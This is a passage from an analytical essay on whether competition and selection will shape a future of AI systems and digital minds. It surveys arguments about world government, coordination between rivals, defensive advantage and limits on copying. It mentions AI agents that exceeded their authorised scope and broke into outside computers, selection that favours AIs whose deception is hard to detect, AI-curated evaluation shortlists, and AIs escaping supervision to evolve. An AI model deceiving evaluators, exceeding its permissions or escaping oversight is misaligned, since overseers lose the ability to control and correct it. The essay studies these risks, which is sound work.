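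That is a fair reply about deliberate deception, but selection can produce deception without any intention. Cuckoos lay their eggs in other birds' nests. Many host species throw out eggs that look different from their own, which has selected for cuckoos whose eggs resemble the hosts'. Evaluators who delete every AI they catch breaking rules could similarly be left with the ones whose rule-breaking is hardest to detect. In the small model above, *d* would then fall from round to round. Hosts have also become better at spotting foreign eggs, so the outcome depends on which side improves faster.

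Another difference from chickens is that AI systems already do part of the breeder's job. If they come to write the tests, produce the training data and grade the candidates for the next model, the person who approves the result will be choosing from a shortlist that AI systems drew up. That person could still reject the whole list, but would need an independent way to know that something was wrong with it.

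Finally, unlike chickens on a farm, AI systems might come to run most of our institutions. This could happen without any of them seizing power or disobeying anyone, a possibility called gradual disempowerment. Governments look after their citizens partly because they need taxpayers, workers and soldiers. Companies need employees and customers, and even cultures depend on people to continue. As AI systems take over these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve people. Each replacement may make sense on its own, and a company or country that refuses may fall behind.

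Losses in one area can also worsen losses in others. A company that no longer needs many workers could use its profits to lobby for laws that suit automated companies, and a government that gets most of its revenue from those companies would have little reason to refuse. People might keep their property and still lose their influence over the rules that protect it. Successful breeding wouldn't prevent this, because perfectly obedient AI systems could make people just as unnecessary as selfish ones could.

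Oil-exporting countries offer some evidence of how governments behave when they don't depend on their citizens' work. In 2001, the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic than similar countries. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods and reported in 2011 that growing dependence on oil didn't generally make them less democratic. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Institutions can therefore outlast the conditions that produced them, although Norway still depends on its citizens' work for nearly everything except oil.

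Friederich (2024), in *Symbiosis, not alignment, as the goal for liberal democracies*, argues that AGI which reliably does what its operators want would concentrate power in their hands, with potentially catastrophic results. He tentatively suggests that liberal democracies might instead aim for AGI that lives in a kind of symbiosis with people and isn't under any group's command. This would mean giving up some of the control that makes domestication reassuring. Boudry reports that after their joint work, Friederich worries less about evolution making AI selfish but still worries about other catastrophes. Boudry says he himself now takes the evolutionary danger more seriously.

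People also control AI systems less firmly than farmers control chickens. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had gone beyond their authorised scope during tests and broken into other organisations' computers. This is limited evidence that people can't always contain AI agents, though the companies still decided which models to keep running.

### Going feral

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become dangerously selfish if they reproduced without human supervision and competed for resources over many generations. They compare this to domesticated animals going feral. An extreme version is the computer scientist Pedro Domingos's Robotic Park, in which an army walls off a huge area of jungle and fills it with robots that fight over a factory. The winners get to build more robots like themselves.

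Chickens have also gone feral on the Hawaiian island of Kauai. People say some escaped during hurricanes in 1982 and 1992, and these birds bred with the descendants of chickens that Polynesian settlers had brought centuries earlier. Thousands now roam the island and choose their own mates. Natural selection affects them much more than it affects broilers, but they have no more influence over the island's government than broilers do, because they can't plan.

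To evolve outside human control, AI systems would need chips and electricity that nobody could withhold. Their copies would also have to differ in ways that later copies inherited. Most computer viruses spread without supervision but don't mutate, so they don't adapt unless someone rewrites them. Finally, the copying would have to continue for many generations before anyone stopped it, though software might go through those generations quickly.

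Boudry and Friederich add that even escaped AI systems might avoid blind selection by planning their own evolution, and they ask why a superintelligence would leave it to chance. A single AI without rivals probably wouldn't, but if thousands were competing, each could design its successors carefully and still not control whose successors did best, much like Moravec's Exes.

Breeding could also turn into natural selection without any AI escaping, if refusing to copy a system became too expensive. A developer can still choose which models to breed if withholding a deceptive one would lose it 5 per cent of its sales. But if withholding the model would put it out of business, and rivals would release a similar one anyway, its choice has little effect on which models spread.

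## What could stop the competition

A developer that would go bankrupt by refusing to copy a profitable but deceptive model can survive refusing only if its rivals also refuse or their success stops being a threat. Assadi describes three barriers that could create one of these conditions worldwide. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that almost nobody wants. Without one, separate powers might agree to avoid such practices. And if defence were much easier than attack, each power could live as it liked, whatever its competitors did.

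### A world government

Assadi starts from the sociologist Max Weber's definition of a state, an organisation that successfully claims a monopoly on legitimate force. A world government would have this monopoly wherever people or their successors live, including in space. It could, for example, forbid designers to remove the love of leisure from uploads, and there would be no rival state to gain an advantage by allowing it.

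A world government might form peacefully, as national leaders hand over powers to international bodies. At present these bodies can rarely compel anyone. The International Atomic Energy Agency can withhold help with civilian nuclear power from a country it believes is building a bomb, but it can't use force. A world government could also grow out of a movement that nobody expects. In AD 600, someone wondering whether one state would ever rule the Middle East and North Africa would have thought of Persia or Byzantium, because Islam did not yet exist.

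The other route is conquest, which might become possible if growth suddenly accelerated in one country. By Assadi's figures, the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent, and he suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15 per cent to 95. That would be a much bigger jump, because Britain's output grew about 17-fold relative to the rest of the world's, and the same gain would take a country from 15 per cent to about 76. Reaching 95 would require a gain of more than a hundredfold.

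Even a huge economic lead might not be enough for one country to conquer another. North Korea is far poorer than South Korea, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery within range of Seoul make it very dangerous to attack. But if only one country could block nuclear missiles, it might conquer the others without being much richer.

History gives some support both to the forecast that a world government will form and to the forecast that none will. Life has organized on larger scales over time, from single cells to animals to animal societies, and humans have gone from foraging bands to cities, empires and superpowers, so a world state could be the next step. But no state has ever ruled the whole world. To end the competition permanently, a world government would also have to last. If one broke up after a million years, competition could still shape the remaining hundreds of millions of years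 that Earth would be habitable.

### Agreements between rivals

Rivals can sometimes restrain themselves without a central authority. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey divided their waters into spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day, so that everyone got the best spots in turn. They enforced the scheme themselves, which was fairly easy because anyone whose turn it was at a good spot had a reason to chase off intruders. Governments did something similar worldwide when they phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

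Agreement is harder when a rival that cheats could destroy you. Assadi draws on the political scientist James Fearon's analysis of why countries fight even though war is wasteful. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100, the first has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and fighting would do 10 worth of damage to each. War is then worth 50 to the first country and 30 to the second, so both would prefer any split that gives the first between 50 and 70.

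Two countries may fail to agree on how to divide territory because they have different information. Suppose the territory is worth 100 and each country would lose 10 by fighting. If each thinks it has a 65 per cent chance of winning, each expects to get 55 from a war, and no split can give both of them that much. They could compare their forces, but a country that reveals where its missiles are makes them easier to destroy. Even if they agree on the odds, one country may refuse to give up 60 per cent of the territory because the other would then be stronger and could come back for the rest.

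Future cryptography could help by letting a country prove one fact about its weapons without revealing anything else. Countries could also deposit money with a neutral party and lose it if they broke their word. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi gives the example of the United States and Iran, which used frozen Iranian assets to settle most of their citizens' claims after the 1979 revolution. But a deposit only deters cheating that is worth less than the deposit, so it wouldn't deter a country that could take over the world by cheating.

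Rivals might build robots together to enforce a treaty, if neither could secretly sabotage them. A 2015 programming contest suggests that sabotage would be hard to rule out. Contestants had to write software for a disarmament inspection that compared a scanned object with a real warhead and reported whether they matched. The software had to look legitimate to expert judges but secretly accept fakes. The winning entry changed how much of the data it compared, so that an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a bomb.

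Some writers expect advanced AI systems to cooperate almost perfectly, because they could read each other's code and rewrite their own to make promises binding. Assadi isn't convinced, because if these systems are neural networks, they may understand their own code little better than we understand our brains.

He is also cautious about the hope that greater wealth will make conflict less attractive. Someone with a billion dollars gains little from a second billion and could lose everything in a fight over it. But the gain is small because of human psychology, and an agent that wanted as many copies of itself as possible might value the second billion as much as the first.

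The agreements that governments and AI companies reached in 2026 fall far short of what would be needed to stop the competition. The United States and China agreed on a dialogue about superintelligence and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). Days later, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors, MercoPress reported in *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (September 2026). Neither limits how many AI systems anyone may run. In January, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, had published papers on more ambitious ideas, including a world government and a global convention to govern a rapid AI-driven acceleration of progress.

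### Defence on Earth and in space

A strong enough defensive advantage would make agreement unnecessary. Farmers displaced foragers across the continents, but for thousands of years they couldn't reach the most isolated of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, where some people still live by foraging. In the interview with Hear This Idea, Assadi imagines protecting every country in a similar way with a bomb that could destroy the world. No country would then dare interfere with a neighbour's way of life, but a single mistake could kill everyone.

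Space might provide safer islands, since an attacker has to cross enormous distances in plain view. A faster attacker gives less warning. Suppose someone ten light years away launches a projectile at a tenth of the speed of light. Light from the launch arrives after ten years and the projectile after a hundred, so an observer who notices the launch has 90 years to prepare. If the projectile travels at 99 per cent of the speed of light, the observer has 37 days.

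Even at the slower speed, a one-tonne projectile would carry about as much energy as 100 million tonnes of TNT, roughly twice the largest nuclear explosion in history. A small habitat with 90 years' warning could move out of the way, but a planet couldn't. The projectile could also come from any direction, and the victims might not know whom to retaliate against. *Colder Wars*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern mentioned in the interview, argues that this favours whoever strikes first, though Assadi takes no strong view.

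In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will put groups of galaxies permanently out of each other's reach. Each group would then be completely safe from outsiders, but rivals within it could still fight.

Safe borders also don't prevent a race for unclaimed territory like the one Hanson modelled. Even if nobody fought, the greediest settlers might still claim most stars. A defensive advantage matters to patient settlers, such as Shulman's Eudaimonians, mainly because it lets them safely stop waiting.

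### A lower bound

Assadi finds it hard to see how people could avoid an evolutionary future without any of the three barriers. If they can't, the probability of such a future must be at least

$$P(\text{no }G)\times P(\text{no }M\mid\text{no }G)\times P(\text{no }D\mid\text{no }G,\text{ no }M)$$

where *G* is a world government, *M* is strong multilateral coordination and *D* is a strong defensive advantage. The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the three probabilities are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5. The chance of an evolutionary future is then at least 15 per cent. If there is also a 20 per cent chance that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first, this falls to 12 per cent.

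Assadi argues that we would need to be very confident about the barriers to dismiss an evolutionary future, though he doesn't defend any particular numbers. Even someone who thought each barrier had only a 30 per cent chance of being missing, given that the earlier ones were missing, would put the chance of such a future at nearly 3 per cent.

The probabilities have to be conditional because the barriers affect one another. For example, technology that strongly favours defence makes world conquest harder, so if no world government ever forms, that is some evidence that technology favours defence.

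The argument is weakest where it assumes that competition always decides the outcome when the barriers are missing. Bostrom describes one way it might not. Suppose two coalitions of ruthless agents each control 45 per cent of the world's resources, and agents who still care about music control the other 10 per cent. Each coalition needs the music lovers' support to win, so they can demand a guarantee of safety in return for joining. If advanced minds can bind themselves permanently to an alliance, the winners have to honour the guarantee. The less efficient type then survives, which wouldn't happen among competing plants.

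The victorious alliance would be a kind of world government, so this isn't quite a counterexample. But it does mean that a barrier could appear late, as a result of the competition, and still save some of what people value. In other possible exceptions, the competitors vary too little for selection to change much, or the patient ones keep their values until the race ends.

If competition led somewhere unwanted in only 70 per cent of the cases without barriers, those cases would contribute 10.5 percentage points instead of 15. But a barrier only makes choice possible, and a world government might neglect the problem or fail to solve it. If an evolutionary future still occurred in a fifth of the cases with a barrier, that would add 17 percentage points, bringing the total to 27.5 per cent. So the 15 per cent in this invented example is a lower bound only if we accept Assadi's assumption, but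 the probability could easily be higher.

### Bostrom's singleton

If competition would eliminate agents with worthwhile lives, Bostrom proposes changing what it rewards. Laws and taxes already affect who prospers. A government could tax uploads that outsource parts of their minds and subsidise those that stay whole. This would give up less than a ban, because outsourcing would continue where it was most useful. Agents without worthwhile lives could also remain, as long as they didn't crowd out the others.

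Suppose outsourcers' wealth grows by 3 per cent a year, other uploads' wealth grows by 2 per cent, and a country has equally rich groups of each. A tax on the outsourcers that transferred half a percentage point of growth to the others would let both groups grow by 2.5 per cent, so neither would displace the other. But a neighbouring country of only outsourcers would still grow by 3 per cent. If the two countries started equally rich, the one with the tax would have only 8 per cent of their combined wealth after 500 years.

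Selection between countries has then replaced selection between individuals. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution for long, because it has no outside competitors.

A singleton could be a democracy, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a lasting alliance or even a shared moral code that included provisions for its own enforcement. It might interfere very little in daily life. Enforcing its laws across a galaxy would be hard, so Bostrom suggests sending out only settlers who deeply want to obey the basic laws and to create successors who want the same. Safety standards would keep rising until the chance of defection approached zero.

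Each colony's risk of defecting would have to fall quickly as the number of colonies grew. If the number of colonies doubled each generation while each colony's risk halved, the expected number of defections per generation would stay the same, and sooner or later a colony would defect. Hanson has suggested that a world government might prefer to forbid interstellar settlement, since distant colonies could escape its control.

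The obvious danger of a singleton, which Bostrom acknowledges, is that an oppressive regime could become global and permanent. Assadi cites Bryan Caplan's point that a totalitarian world state would have no freer neighbours to give its subjects, or even its rulers, the idea that life could be better. Such a state could also stagnate without falling behind anyone. Past tyrannies have often lost wars or fallen behind richer countries, so competition between states gives people some protection from their own governments.

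Hanson worries less about evolved futures than about global control. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he expects that uploads working most of the time for subsistence wages would generally find their lives worth living. Most of our ancestors lived near subsistence too, and few of us think their lives were worthless. Assadi mentions Hanson's concern that a world government would "rot", as organisms, legal systems, software and companies seem to do with age. Younger companies can replace one that has become rigid, but a world government would have no rivals to replace it.

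Hanson is right that a poor or unchosen future needn't be bad. The uploads' own satisfaction is weaker evidence, though, because competition might favour uploads who were satisfied with almost anything. The fear of rot is also in some tension with the fear of permanent tyranny, because a world government that decayed far enough would collapse, and competition would resume. The worst case is a decayed government that machines keep in power.

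### Votes and incomes for minds that can copy themselves

A government strong enough to control copying would still have to decide how much to allow. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) argues that some widely accepted principles become incompatible once minds can multiply at will. Suppose a country of ten million people pays everyone $20,000 a year, which costs $200 billion. A thousand digital minds with equal rights then start doubling in number every month. After 20 months there are about a billion of them, and an equal share of the same budget is less than $200 a year, which might support a digital mind but not a human.

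Giving more to those who need more could make things worse for people. If the money that keeps a person alive for a day could run a digital mind for a year, a government that wanted to do the most good per dollar would fund the digital mind. The billion digital minds would also have about 99 per cent of the votes, so they could rewrite the rules on income and property.

Shulman and Bostrom consider a world where anyone could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Governments would probably limit births. They might issue a fixed number of permits, or require parents to set aside enough money in advance to support each child. If people could duplicate themselves as adults, the original might have to share one vote with all the copies. If we would restrict humans in these ways, applying the same rules to digital minds wouldn't be prejudice against machines.

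Requiring a deposit for each new copy would change the competition without ending it. Suppose the deposit is $100,000 and a group's savings grow by 5 per cent a year. The group's numbers couldn't grow by more than about 5 per cent a year in the long run, however quickly its members could copy themselves. Groups that saved more would still grow faster. A fixed number of permits would stop overall growth, but if owners could sell their permits, the most determined copiers might gradually buy them all.

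Any limit on copying would need to be enforced wherever there are computers. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) says that society would have to be able to monitor even privately owned machines. It suggests that a digital inspector could look at everything on a computer, report only whether it had found a crime, and forget the rest. This might protect privacy better than a human inspector would, but a single country that refused inspections could still become a haven for copying.

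Limits on copying might also prevent the existence of digital minds that would have had happy lives. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise that gives digital minds 99.99 per cent of all resources and people 0.01 per cent. If digital minds made the economy a million times larger, the human share would be a hundred times everything people have today.

The harder problem is keeping the bargain once people are a tiny and less capable minority. One proposal is to create a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold it and would design their successors to want the same. It is unclear whether it would be right to engineer minds to consent, even if they were glad to exist. A dictator could use the same method to create loyal subjects.

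### Whether early choices last

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that arrangements made this century could significantly affect the distant future, even though governments fall and treaties lapse. He compares history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves unpredictably for a while but always ends up in one slot. Like Assadi, he thinks AGI could keep to a ruler's aims long after human successors would have abandoned them.

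MacAskill imagines a dominant power that wants to preserve a constitution forever. It trains an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, makes every military and police robot obey the constitution, and stores copies of the AGI in many places. Whenever the enforcing AGIs have learned a great deal, the power restarts an original copy to check that their aims haven't changed. This would be like Americans being able to ask James Madison what he had meant instead of leaving the question to the Supreme Court. Two rival powers could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could verify that the other's robots were loyal to the treaty.

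Such a constitution would protect a government from internal change, but a stronger rival could still overthrow it. MacAskill therefore also considers global dominance by one power, and a lasting defensive advantage that would let several powers coexist. These closely match two of Assadi's barriers. Stopping the competition in these ways could therefore also make an early mistake permanent.

People might want this kind of permanence anyway. Bostrom and Shulman observe that if digital societies had wars and revolutions as often as ours have, but measured in their own faster time, a human could live through an enormous number of them. If a digital society ran a hundred times faster than ours and had one revolution per subjective century, an 80-year-old human would have lived through about 80 revolutions.

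MacAskill estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the expected variance in the future's value, a measure of how far apart the good and bad possibilities are. He attributes most of that reduction to events other than human extinction or an AI takeover. The estimate is a personal judgement, and he says in a summary published by Forethought, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, that he isn't very confident the events will occur. Nobody has built an institution that can keep its aims fixed for even a thousand years while it learns. But even a modest chance of setting the course of the distant future would make early choices important, so his conclusion doesn't require certainty.

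Permanence could also stop moral progress. If moral views improve partly because each generation questions what its parents believed, a generation that could design its successors to agree with it might end that progress, even without a dictator. The US Constitution, written in 1787, barred Congress from ending the import of slaves before 1808 and required states to hand back people who had escaped from slavery. An enforcer loyal only to the authors' aims might have defended those clauses forever. Even if a permanently enforced constitution allowed amendments, as the American one does, its first authors would still decide what later generations could amend.
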